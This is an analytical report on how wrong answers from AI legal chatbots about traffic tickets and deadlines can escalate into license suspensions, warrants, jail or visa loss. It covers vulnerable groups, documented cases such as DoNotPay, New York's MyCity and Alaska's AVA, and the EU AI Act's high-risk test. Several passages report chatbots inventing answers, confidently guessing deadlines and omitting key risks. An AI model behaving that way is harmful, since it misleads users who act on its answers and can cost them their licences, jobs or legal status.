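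But a deployer whose chatbot gives out deadlines needs to know how often missing one leads to escalation. During the Florida study, drivers who hadn't paid or asked for a hearing within 30 days lost their licenses immediately, so their chance of a suspension was close to 100%, not 8%. A wrong due date can cause someone who would have paid on time, as most drivers do, to lose their license, at least until they pay.

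The chance of jail is harder to work out. Gaebler, Barghouty and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten but not gone*, used county jail booking records to estimate that about 38,000 people a year in Texas and 8,000 in Wisconsin went to jail between 2005 and 2018 only because they hadn't paid a court debt. Where the records gave the original offense, 64% of the charges were for traffic violations. Half of the people jailed for debt were out within about a day, but some stayed much longer, which raised the average stay in Wisconsin to 6.2 days.

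Texas courts issued 4.9 million warrants for unpaid fines from 2012 through 2018, or about 700,000 a year. People jailed over these debts had an average of 1.5 warrants each. If that is typical of everyone with a warrant, about 467,000 people a year had one, and about 38,000 of them (8%) went to jail.

That 8% could be too high or too low. Warrants from earlier years can remain active, so the true number of people at risk each year may be larger and the rate lower. But the count of people jailed leaves out those held in city jails and anyone jailed on another charge at the same time, so the rate may instead be higher. The rate also changes with policy. Texas jailed about half as many people per resident over unpaid fines in 2018 as in 2015, after a series of lawsuits and a new state law.

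The table gives the best available figure for each step.

| Step | Best figure | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver doesn't pay on time | Under 10% | Florida traffic fines, in Mello |
| Ticket leads to a suspension for nonpayment | At most 8% | Florida speeders, 2011–2015, in Mello |
| Court debt leads to a warrant | 46% within 44 months | Oklahoma County misdemeanor defendants without debt relief, in Bing and colleagues |
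| Warrant leads to jail | About 8% a year | Texans with warrants for unpaid fines, in Gaebler and colleagues |
| Suspension causes job loss | No reliable figure | |
| Police catch a suspended driver | No figure | |
| Wrong AI answer causes a missed deadline | No figure | |

Multiplying these rates (10% for late payment, 46% for a warrant and 8% for jail) would give about 4 drivers in every 1,000, a figure that wouldn't describe drivers in any of the three states. The Oklahoma defendants owed far more than a typical driver, and the Texas rate covers a single year while the Oklahoma rate covers almost four.

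Gaebler and colleagues found that in Oklahoma traffic cases that led to a warrant for nonpayment, half of the warrants were issued within about five months of the case being filed. The average was closer to eleven months because some took years. Drivers in these cases owed an average of almost $500, compared with a little over $200 in traffic cases overall. This links warrants to larger debts, but it doesn't show how much the debt itself contributes to warrants.

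No figure exists for how often minor matters escalate when people miss a deadline because an AI system misled them. These people may do better than others who miss deadlines, because someone who asked a chatbot for the due date was presumably planning to respond and may well pay as soon as a late notice arrives. That would keep many of these cases from going beyond a late fee. The intention to pay would help much less if the notice went to an old address, or if the driver could afford the original fine but not the fine plus the late fee.

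## For whom is a small legal matter serious?

Two people who get the same wrong answer about the same ticket can differ in how likely the mistake is to escalate, how much they lose if it does, and how well they can notice and correct it in time. A driver with savings, a fixed address and an office job does well on all three. When the late notice arrives, the driver pays, and the error costs $100.

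The size of a possible loss, its likelihood and a person's ability to prevent it don't always go together. A truck driver can lose far more than an office worker over a speeding conviction, but may have a lawyer to fight it. A foreign student may face only a small chance of serious trouble, but have almost no way to prevent it. A deployer that assumes only poor people face high stakes will therefore miss some of the people with the most to lose.

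### People who can't pay at once

Poverty mainly raises the chance of escalation. A driver who can't afford a $466 ticket has to ask for a lower fine or a payment plan and then meet every installment date. Each date is another chance for a chatbot to be wrong. If a chatbot gives the wrong date 2% of the time, as in the invented example at the start, and its errors are independent, a driver who asks about 13 dates, one for the request and 12 for the installments, has a 23% chance of being given at least one wrong date, compared with 2% for a driver who asks about only one.

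The standard advice may also fail these drivers. One man who owed $4,300 in traffic fines and fees couldn't get a payment plan because it required 25% of the penalties up front. Police arrested him for failing to pay, and he spent 24 days in jail and lost his job. A chatbot that told him to ask for a payment plan would have given him sensible advice that he couldn't use.

The debt can also keep people from getting work that would help them repay it. Woods lists trouble finding work or housing and the loss of voting rights among the possible consequences of unpaid traffic debt. Some cities refuse to hire people who owe them money.

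### Who gets tickets and who owes

Police in many states stop Black drivers more often than white drivers and are more likely to ticket Black drivers after a stop. This matters to a deployer because a driver with several earlier tickets is more likely to have an old debt or a suspended license, which makes missing the next deadline more dangerous.

A Washington Post analysis found that 62% of the fines drivers got from cameras and police in Washington, D.C., between 2016 and 2020, or $467 million, came from neighborhoods that were at least 70% Black and had a median household income below $50,000. Overwhelmingly white neighborhoods with incomes above $100,000 accounted for about $96 million. But the analysis counted fines by where drivers got them, and a camera on a commuter road also catches people from the suburbs, so these figures don't show how much the residents owed.

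According to ProPublica, majority-Black neighborhoods in Chicago accounted for 22% of the city's tickets over about a decade but 40% of its ticket debt. By those shares, the average ticket there left about 2.4 times as much debt as a ticket elsewhere. Some of the gap may come from larger fines rather than missed payments. Still, a deployer that estimated each neighborhood's exposure from its number of tickets would probably underestimate it where tickets do the most damage.

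Neither race nor income alone reliably shows for whom a small legal matter is serious. In North Carolina, Crozier and Garrett found that license suspensions were most strongly associated with the populations of white people below the poverty line and Black people above it. A driver's earlier tickets and unpaid debts affect the stakes more directly, and a chatbot can ask about them.

### Commercial drivers

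Federal rules treat some common traffic offenses as serious for anyone who holds the commercial license that truck and bus drivers need. The list in the federal regulation, eCFR's *Disqualification of drivers*, includes driving at least 15 miles per hour over the limit, following too closely, erratic lane changes and using a hand-held phone at the wheel of a commercial vehicle. A second conviction for any listed offense within three years bars the driver from commercial driving for 60 days. A third brings a 120-day ban, which states must add to any earlier ban, according to eCFR's *Third serious traffic violation*.

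The stakes therefore depend on facts that a chatbot can't get from the driver's question. A driver with a clean record faces no federal ban over a single speeding conviction, but one who followed another truck too closely two years ago faces 60 days without commercial work. Speeding counts for this purpose only at 15 miles per hour or more over the limit. If the driver was in a private car, the conviction counts only if it also results in the loss of their license or their right to drive.

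The ban also follows from the conviction itself, even if the driver met every deadline. In California, paying a ticket counts as a conviction. "Pay the fine by the due date" is good advice for most drivers, but a trucker with one earlier conviction who follows it could lose two months of work. A tester who checked the chatbot's answer against the ticket would find the amount and the date correct and give the answer a perfect score.

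Missing the deadline would not be much safer, because a California court can convict the driver in their absence. Before the deadline, a trucker in this position needs to know that contesting the ticket may be worth far more than the fine.

Arizona traffic judges and hearing officers said in interviews that people rarely bring a lawyer to traffic court, except for commercial truckers, whose companies regularly provide one. A lawyer would probably catch a chatbot's bad advice if the driver called before paying the ticket, but a self-employed trucker may have no lawyer to call.

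### Foreign students

Before 2025, a foreign student in the United States had good reason to consider a speeding ticket minor. Under the regulation set out in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* (2025), a criminal conviction ended a student's legal status if the crime was violent and carried a possible sentence of more than a year. In March 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began terminating students' records over much less serious matters.

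The records are in SEVIS, the database that schools and the government use to track foreign students. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), an ICE official said under questioning that the agency ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through a national crime database and got more than 16,000 hits. After checking whether the hits matched the right people, ICE staff sent about 6,400 names to the State Department.

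The State Department revoked more than 3,000 student visas and told ICE to terminate the students' records. It gave the same instruction for students whose visas had already expired, though an expired visa doesn't by itself end a student's right to stay. On April 10 the government told Congress that it had terminated more than 4,700 records, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025).

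A hit didn't mean the student had committed a crime, because the database includes people with arrests but no convictions, and even missing persons. The official testified that his staff had reviewed the charge and the outcome in each case. But the student at the center of that hearing, Akshar Patel, had faced only reckless driving charges, which were dismissed, according to NPR's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

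The 31 students who sued in Michigan reported contacts with the justice system such as speeding tickets and dismissed charges. Most of them learned what had happened from their schools, which had noticed the change during routine database checks. In emails, the schools variously told them to stop working immediately, consult a lawyer or arrange to leave the country. Students who lose their status get no grace period to prepare to leave, and their permission to work off campus ends automatically.

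Government lawyers argued that terminating a student's record didn't by itself end the student's legal status, but schools and employers acted as if it did. A recent graduate told NPR that he had to resign from his job at the Florida Department of Revenue. He believed the cause was a dismissed charge of failing to yield to a police officer, which he had explained to a judge years before.

### What happened to the students later

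On April 25, 2025, after judges had ruled against it in dozens of cases, the government said it would restore the records. In early May, though, the records of eight students at Western Michigan University still showed 15 to 27 days out of status. ICE had added a note saying that the restoration applied from the original date, but school officials couldn't see it.

A federal judge in California issued a nationwide order on May 22 to protect the affected students. The judge found that restoring their records couldn't undo the disruption to their education and jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. The court later narrowed the order to let the government arrest a student on new information unrelated to the terminations, but still barred it from reversing the restorations. In July 2026 the court declined to dismiss the students' lawsuit, according to Courthouse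 News Service's *International students continue to challenge Trump admin* (2026).

ICE adopted a policy that lets it terminate a student's record as soon as the State Department revokes the student's visa. Before that, students with a revoked visa could usually stay and finish their studies, though they couldn't return if they left the country.

By August 2026 the State Department had revoked more than 175,000 visas of all types, most of them after what it called law enforcement encounters. Greene (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* that the department named reckless driving among the offenses behind a "significant share" of them, although it listed assault, drunk driving, theft and drug crimes as the leading causes. By October 20 the total had passed 300,000, according to EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return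 Top 300,000*. These totals don't show how many people lost a visa over an ordinary traffic ticket.

The risk that a ticket posed to a student in 2025 is also unknown. About 1 in 200 of the students whose names ICE checked had a confirmed match, but most of the others had presumably never been in trouble with the police. The risk for a student with a traffic charge on file must have been higher, but it can't be calculated without a count of such students.

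Correct deadlines from a chatbot would have prevented few of these losses, because ICE acted on the original charge, sometimes long after a court had dismissed it. But a wrong date could still lead to a warrant or a misdemeanor charge for failing to appear, and that may put a student in a crime database when the ticket alone would not have.

The stakes for students also changed, even though the tickets, the courts and the chatbots did not. A deployer that read the regulation in February 2025 would have concluded that a student couldn't lose their status over a speeding ticket. That was a fair reading of the law, but within two months deployers could no longer rely on it to predict what the government would do.

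### People on probation, caregivers and people who are hard to reach

Courts generally forbid people on probation to commit new crimes and often require them to report any contact with the police. An ordinary speeding ticket may make little difference to someone on probation, but willfully missing the court date is a misdemeanor in California, so it could violate probation. The judge could then jail the person for the earlier offense. It is unclear how often this happens. If the user mentions only the ticket, nothing in the conversation would prompt a chatbot to raise this risk.

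Even a short jail stay is serious for someone who cares for a child or a disabled relative alone. Many jail stays over court debts last only about a day, but that can be long enough to leave a child with nobody to collect them from school.

Caring for someone can also make escalation more likely. One father was paying off his traffic penalties in installments until he quit his job to look after his two-year-old, who had leukemia. The court suspended his license and refused to hear his case until he paid the rest. A young man with heavy family responsibilities kept missing court dates, and his debt grew to more than $1,000. Researchers and advocates tend to collect such cases because the harm was severe, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

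People without a stable address are less able to correct an error. A late notice gives a misled driver a second chance only if it reaches them, and the returned surveys in Wake County suggest that many suspended drivers didn't receive theirs.

Someone who reads little English may get the notice but be unable to use it, so they might photograph it and ask the chatbot what it means. If the chatbot misread the date the first time, it may well do so again, and the person can't easily check its answer against the notice. A fluent reader would often spot the mistake at a glance. This seems likely from how people use these tools, but it isn't a measured effect.

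### One ticket, three drivers

Suppose three people each get a ticket in California in 2026 for driving 16 miles per hour over the limit. One is a salaried citizen. Another is a truck driver who was driving a truck at the time and has one earlier serious conviction from the past three years. The third is a foreign student on a visa.

| | Salaried citizen | Truck driver | Student on a visa |
|---|---|---|---|
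| Pays on time | Fine and a conviction | Fine, a conviction and 60 days without commercial driving | Fine, a conviction and a small, unknown risk to the visa |
| Misses the deadline because of a wrong date | Late fee of up to $100, possibly a suspended license or a warrant | The same, but a suspension stops all paid driving | The same, but a warrant or misdemeanor charge could also endanger the visa |
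| Chance to correct the mistake | Good, if the notice arrives | Fair, if an employer provides a lawyer | Good with the court, poor with immigration authorities |

The truck driver can lose two months of work even if the chatbot makes no error about the deadline. The student can settle everything with the traffic court and still have trouble with another part of the government, which may give no warning. For the citizen, the ticket is about as minor as it looks, so a deployer that tested its chatbot only on people like the citizen would find nothing wrong.

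### Are the most exposed people also the likeliest users?

People who can't afford a lawyer have a reason to use a free chatbot, and many of them would struggle to recover from a missed deadline. If they use the chatbot more than other drivers do, figures for all ticketed drivers will understate the harm among its users. Suppose a wrong date would cause serious loss to 2% of all ticketed drivers but 10% of the chatbot's users. A deployer that relied on the figure for all drivers would expect only a fifth of the serious cases that occur.

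The idea that the most exposed people are also the most likely to use AI is plausible but not yet proven. Poorer drivers do seem to be more exposed, as the Chicago debt figures suggest and as Mello found when comparing drivers' unpaid bills after a speeding ticket in Florida. But the Clio and Uswitch surveys show only that many people would take a legal question to AI, not that poorer people are more likely to do so.

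It could even be wrong. People with more money and education are often the first to take up new software. The price of a lawyer also matters less for a ticket than for a divorce or an eviction, because so few drivers bring a lawyer to traffic court. An engineer with a $466 ticket may prefer a free answer to a lawyer's bill as much as a cleaner does.

Difficulty seems more likely than income to explain who asks. A driver who can afford to pay a simple ticket has little to ask. Someone who asks is more likely to have already missed a date, to be short of money, or to be worried about a job or a visa. Most of the conversations that Mohseni and Spanakis classified were about the users' own situations, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't compare those users with people who had the same problem and never asked.

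The answer will also differ between deployers. A legal-aid group that accepts only clients below a certain income already knows that its users are poor. A court that prints a link to its chatbot on every ticket will probably get a broader mix of drivers, though not the ones who pay without asking anything. If a trucking company gave its drivers the same chatbot, the usual advice to pay on time could be wrong for a large share of them.

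## What has happened when AI was used for small legal matters?

Regulators, journalists and court staff have documented several cases in which AI gave people wrong answers about legal matters or wrongly issued tickets. They describe the errors in some detail but say much less about what happened to the people affected. The cases are therefore better evidence of how AI fails than of how often its failures lead to a warrant or a lost job.

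### DoNotPay's untested "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, which advertised itself as the world's first robot lawyer, sold a subscription for help with speeding tickets, parking tickets, small claims and many other legal problems. The subscription at one time cost $36 every two months. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, accused the company of misleading its customers.

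According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, the company claimed that its AI applied the law to each subscriber's situation and avoided problems with filing deadlines, compensation limits and jurisdiction. But its employees hadn't tested the quality of most of its legal features, and it had no lawyers checking them. None of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of US laws and court decisions.

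The service also asked for very few facts. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase. The chatbot invited further questions or concerns but answered anything the person typed with the same irrelevant message about profile settings. It then produced a half-page letter demanding money. Subscribers complained that the service hadn't asked for information relevant to their claims and had given them documents they couldn't use.

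DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence. These terms mainly concern what the company says about its product rather than how accurate the product's legal answers must be.

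The complaint gives no count of subscribers who missed a deadline or lost a case. Its detailed examples concern assault, defamation and contracts. An appeal against a parking ticket usually needs fewer facts than a lawsuit over an assault, so the ticket features may have worked better than the features in those examples.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. Reporters tested it in 2024 and found that its advice would lead owners to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It said owners could take a cut of their employees' tips and refuse cash, which a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and it failed to give the correct minimum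 wage.

These mistakes could create a legal problem where none existed. A driver who asks about a ticket already has a case, but a restaurant owner who asks about tips may be complying with the law. If the owner follows the chatbot's advice, they could break the law every payday, and the amount they owe the staff would grow until someone complained.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that the commissioner for small business services had said an error like one by Air Canada's chatbot "can't happen to government", though he may have meant that the city couldn't afford to lose the public's trust. After the reporters published their findings, the city kept its chatbot running, but officials improved some answers and apparently limited the questions it would take. They also told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice, even though it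 was meant to guide business owners on the rules.

The city took the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, almost two years after those tests. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had called it "functionally unusable" and listed cutting it as a way to save money. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the reporting. The chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, the larger project that included the chatbot, by the time of the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

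The reporters showed what the chatbot told people, but not how many owners followed its advice. The city may not have known either. An inspector who finds a violation has little reason to ask whether a chatbot recommended it, and an owner fined a year later may not connect the fine to the chatbot's advice.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system was much more cautious with the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), the probate chatbot that took over a year to build instead of the planned three months. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, says in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (NBC News, 2026) that she would normally release a basic version of new software and improve it later. She held AVA to a higher standard because people would act on its answers and could be seriously harmed if the answers were wrong or incomplete.

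During testing, AVA told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. The developers had instructed AVA to use only the court's own material, but it still invented answers, whichever AI model they used.

The team wrote 91 test questions about probate, and people checked each answer. The checking took so long that the team cut the list to 16 questions, including some that AVA had got wrong. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, says the shorter list had 15 questions.

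A test that short can't show that a chatbot is safe. If the questions were a random sample of what users ask, a chatbot that was wrong 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 16 correctly. A chatbot that was wrong about 3% of the time would have the same chance of answering 91 correctly. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the team would need about 300 correct answers in a row. Alaska's questions weren't a random sample, and the deliberately hard ones make the test more demanding than these figures suggest. But the developers also used the results to improve AVA, so later success on the same questions is weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

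The court also lowered its ambitions. Marz had wanted AVA to listen to a person's situation and guide them through it, as the court's human helpers do. The version released in January 2026 only gives information from the court's probate pages, with links so that users can check it. It doesn't tell people what to do in their own cases, and it comes with a warning that it may make mistakes, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. The chatbot was still on the court's website in May 2026.

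The court keeps transcripts of users' questions and may let outside organizations audit the answers. An audit would be more informative than the short test because it would cover the questions people actually ask. But AVA handles only probate. An Alaskan with 30 days to respond to a traffic ticket can't use it for that, and may turn to a general chatbot that the court has never tested.

### The bus cameras that ticketed parked cars

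In 2024, AI cameras on New York City buses led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets for blocking bus lanes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 went to drivers who had parked legally. Most of the others were sent during a warning period, when drivers were supposed to get a notice but no fine.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, blamed errors in the system's map of the curb and in the timing of the warning period. Hayden AI, which supplies the cameras, said the problem was the configuration, not the AI. That distinction matters to engineers but doesn't change the ticket a driver gets. A deployer that tested only how well the AI recognizes cars would have missed both errors.

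By then the program had issued more than 530,000 tickets since 2019, so the 3,800 known mistakes were about 0.7% of the total. But the errors were not evenly spread. George Han, a doctor who regularly parked in legal spots on one of the affected routes, got at least ten tickets, including three in one day. If a map wrongly marks a legal parking space as illegal, the system will keep ticketing the people who park there.

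Fines in the program start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat violators, according to Mass Transit's *MTA launches more Automated Camera Enforcement systems on bus routes* (2024). A wrong ticket could therefore increase the fine for the next one, even if the driver never broke a rule.

The city says a person reviews every violation its automated cameras detect, but it declined to explain how the reviewers missed these mistakes. One driver's ticket included a photo that showed the car in a legal space. The city also wouldn't say how many reviewers it has. Together, all its cameras record more than 40,000 violations a day. Even at 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 333 hours, or an eight-hour day for 42 people.

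Han first tried to contest his tickets in the usual way, with little success. *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) reports that he received a series of apologies only after a local television station covered his story. The MTA said it had reversed all the mistaken tickets and was refunding anyone who had paid. Most of the harm therefore seems to have been small and temporary. But fixing it took a system-wide correction, and a television station might never have covered a driver with a single wrong ticket.

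Human review also failed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a transit agency wrongly issued $110 tickets to drivers who had parked legally, away from a bus stop, according to Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026). As in New York, the agency said its staff reviewed the cases.

### A parking charge dropped after three years

Rafal Goral, a British driver, used ChatGPT throughout a dispute over a £100 charge from Smart Parking, a private parking company. He had taken 16 minutes to pay after entering a car park in Cornwall in August 2023. He blamed a long queue, a cash-only machine and poor phone reception, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Uses ChatGPT to Fight Parking Charge That Rose to £300* (2026). Smart Parking said he had paid for four hours and overstayed by more than 11 minutes.

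Goral appealed in September 2023 but says he got no reply. In January 2024 a debt collection agency asked him for £170. After months of letters, he heard nothing for about a year and a half, until a different agency wrote to him. The claim eventually reached about £300.

He gave ChatGPT each letter and email, asked it what to do next and used it to prepare his court defense. He also contacted Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, but found the chatbot more useful. Smart Parking withdrew the claim on September 25, 2026, a few weeks before the hearing.

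The case shows that someone without a lawyer can use a chatbot to keep a dispute going for three years and prepare a court defense. Many people would have given up or ignored one of the letters. No judge considered ChatGPT's legal arguments, and the company's reasons for withdrawing are unclear, so the case doesn't show that the arguments were any good. TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’* nevertheless reported that he had won.

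Parking companies sometimes drop claims without giving a reason. In *Parking stories in the News/media*, a forum user, Coupon-mad, quotes a BBC report about a £170 claim over stopping near Bristol Airport. The company also discontinued that claim without explanation just before the hearing. Goral might have had the same result with a template letter.

He also took a risk by refusing the company's offer during mediation to settle for £60. If losing would have cost him £300, refusing made financial sense only if his chance of losing was below 20%, even before counting his time. Goral said he could afford the charge and was fighting on principle. The same advice could be much worse for someone who couldn't pay £300.

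News stories are also a poor guide to how often chatbots succeed, because a driver who beats a parking company with ChatGPT is more likely to make the news than one who follows its advice and loses. In a British survey, 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*.

### The errors that do the most damage

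When each step in a legal matter affects the next, an error matters most if it makes someone miss a step or take one that is hard to reverse. A chatbot could misstate the history of a traffic law without affecting anyone's case, but a driver given one wrong date could lose their license.

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Moffatt could recover his loss because the company that misled him also owed him the discount. A driver who gets a wrong court date from ChatGPT, by contrast, owes the late fee to a court that had no part in the mistake.

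An answer based on the wrong state's law can be wrong about several things at once, including the deadline, whether the person has to appear in court and the penalty for not appearing. Davies gives the example of a chatbot that cites a promising Tennessee ruling to someone facing a charge in Kansas. The ruling may be real, so a user who looks it up could become more confident in advice that doesn't apply to them.

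Chatbots can also leave out the effects of pleading guilty. A driver who asks how to pay a ticket may get accurate instructions but no warning that paying can lead to a conviction, which is usually harder to undo than a late fee.

Chatbots sometimes give this kind of information only if the user knows to ask. When a British charity asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to recommend lawyers for home purchases in one town, all three put a firm that the regulator had penalized at the top of their lists. They provided disciplinary information when the charity specifically asked for it (So, 2026, *UK justice charity warns against taking AI’s advice on law firms*). Similarly, a truck driver who doesn't know about the federal bans is unlikely to ask about them.

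The harm may be to a person's relationships rather than their legal position. Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a mother who nearly sent her son's school a letter threatening to sue. The legal nonprofit thought the letter would have turned staff against her while her son still needed their help. She called the group instead, and her son was back at school the following week.

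All these errors become more likely when a chatbot doesn't ask for a decisive fact. The attorneys who reviewed transcripts for Escher and colleagues criticized chatbots for answering questions before they understood the user's situation and goals. Davies describes a business owner who asks whether a late delivery lets her cancel a contract. The chatbot may summarize the contract correctly but not know that she agreed by email to wait another week.

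The attorneys also found that chatbots' formalistic understanding of the law doesn't reflect the current risks of taking part in a legal process. A chatbot with that fault could have falsely reassured the foreign students whose records the government terminated in 2025.

### How often are the answers wrong?

There is no single reliable error rate for AI answers to ordinary people's legal questions, because recent tests use different questions and count different things as errors. The attorneys in Escher and colleagues' study found problems with the AI's advice in every area of law they reviewed. They mostly criticized it for leaving out options, risks and steps, but they also found false statements about the law and legal procedures. A test that counted only false statements would miss many of these faults.

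Which?, a British consumer group, asked each of six AI tools 40 questions on topics including law, money and health. Its experts found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice that could prove costly. But the test combined accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a tool's overall score doesn't show how often it was wrong about the law.

In 2026, the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, compared chatbots' answers about public services with official government information. Many of the answers were correct, but quality varied a lot, especially on specialized or less common questions, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something. This is worrying for legal deadlines, because a user with an unusual case is more likely to get a wrong answer and may get no warning.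 The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, which are smaller or older than today's best models.

Other results are much more favorable. Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, reached 99% accuracy in legal conversations after its team repeatedly tested and corrected it, according to Thomson Reuters. This suggests careful work on a limited set of topics can make a chatbot highly accurate. Even so, if every error were a wrong deadline, ten of every 1,000 users would get one.

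AI can also do better than a person on a routine problem. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored a human expert's advice to a consumer with a complaint below that of every AI model tested. GPT-4, now an old model, did best. The test used only one scenario and one expert. A good answer mainly had to list standard steps, such as contacting the seller, calling a hotline and filing a complaint online, and many ticket questions are equally routine.

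The most widely quoted error rate comes from a study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. As Davies notes, it found that three research tools for lawyers gave incorrect or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. The study tested older systems on lawyers' research questions, so a deployer can't rely on it to predict how a current chatbot would answer a driver. General chatbots may have since caught up with such tools. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT matched specialized tools on 210 legal research questions, according to AI Lawyer, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

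### Some models guess far more than others

A chatbot that doesn't know a deadline can admit it or make one up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

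These rates apply only to questions a chatbot can't answer, so they aren't overall error rates. Suppose two chatbots each get 1,000 questions about deadlines and can't answer 100 of them. At these rates, one would give 59 wrong dates and the more cautious one would give four. The difference would be smaller if the cautious chatbot could answer fewer questions, but to give as many wrong dates as the other, it would need to have nearly 15 times as many questions it couldn't answer.

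The test covers general factual knowledge, not law, and a chatbot that can read the court's website may guess less often than one that relies on memory. Admitting ignorance can also lead to harm, since some users who get no answer will do nothing. But most could still look at the ticket or call the court, while someone who has confidently been told the wrong date has no reason to do either. A deployer may therefore prevent more harm by choosing a model that guesses less than by choosing one that answers slightly more questions correctly.

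### Do some users get worse answers?

People who describe their problems less completely could get worse answers from the same chatbot. *LexPilot* (2026) includes a small experiment on this with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student read the claims and facts of a real Chinese civil case for two minutes. They then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were bringing the case, and asked whether their claims would succeed.

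The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, compared with 68.1% for the students without legal training. The two groups' messages were similar in length, so the students without training probably left out more of the important facts because they didn't know which ones mattered.

The experiment was small, and the students were describing someone else's case. People may remember their own problems better, although they may also leave out facts that embarrass them. All the participants were at university, so the results don't show how people with less education or people writing in a second language would do. Both groups could plausibly leave out more or be harder to understand. The experiment also measured the students' messages rather than the quality of the answers they would get.

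A deployer can easily miss such differences if its own staff write the test questions. The staff know which facts matter and tend to include them, much as the law students did. A chatbot that does well in testing could then do badly with the people who most need it to ask questions.

Uploading documents can make up for some of what users leave out. Goral gave ChatGPT every letter he received, so he didn't have to describe his case from memory. AVA doesn't accept documents, and Alaska's court tells users not to enter personal information, which protects their privacy but gives the chatbot less information. But a copy of a ticket wouldn't show that the driver is on probation or has an unpaid fine in another county.

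## Does the EU AI Act's high-risk test capture consequence chains?

The European Union's AI Act captures very little of the consequence chain in minor legal matters. It classifies an AI system as high-risk when its purpose is on a list of uses that lawmakers considered dangerous. For courts, that list covers AI that helps a judge decide a case. It leaves out AI that tells a defendant when to respond or finds the address for a court notice, although a mistake in either task can cause someone to lose the case.

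The Act doesn't apply to California's traffic courts, and most of the evidence on escalation is American. But European courts also set deadlines, send notices and rule against people who don't respond, so the same problem with the test arises there. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU that put AI systems on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An American company that sold a legal chatbot in France would have to work out which tier the chatbot belonged in.

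### A closed list of uses

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

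A system is high-risk under Annex III only if it matches one of the particular uses listed within each area. Being used by a court or a school isn't enough. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. The Commission says this spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary rules.

The high-risk rules require systems to perform accurately and allow for human oversight, and require their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to be assessed and reduced. This detailed assessment comes after a system has been classified as high-risk, so the high-risk rules don't require it for a system that isn't on the list.

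Whether a system matches a listed use depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission explains that this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must decide whether the system matches before putting it on the market. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the intended purpose, so it doesn't lower the system's risk tier.

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A court chatbot that is meant to give deadlines and gives a wrong one has failed at its intended purpose, without any misuse or change of purpose. A description of what the system is for doesn't show what happens to the user when it fails.

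### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider whose system matches a listed use can still keep it out of the high-risk tier through an exemption in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a written judgment.
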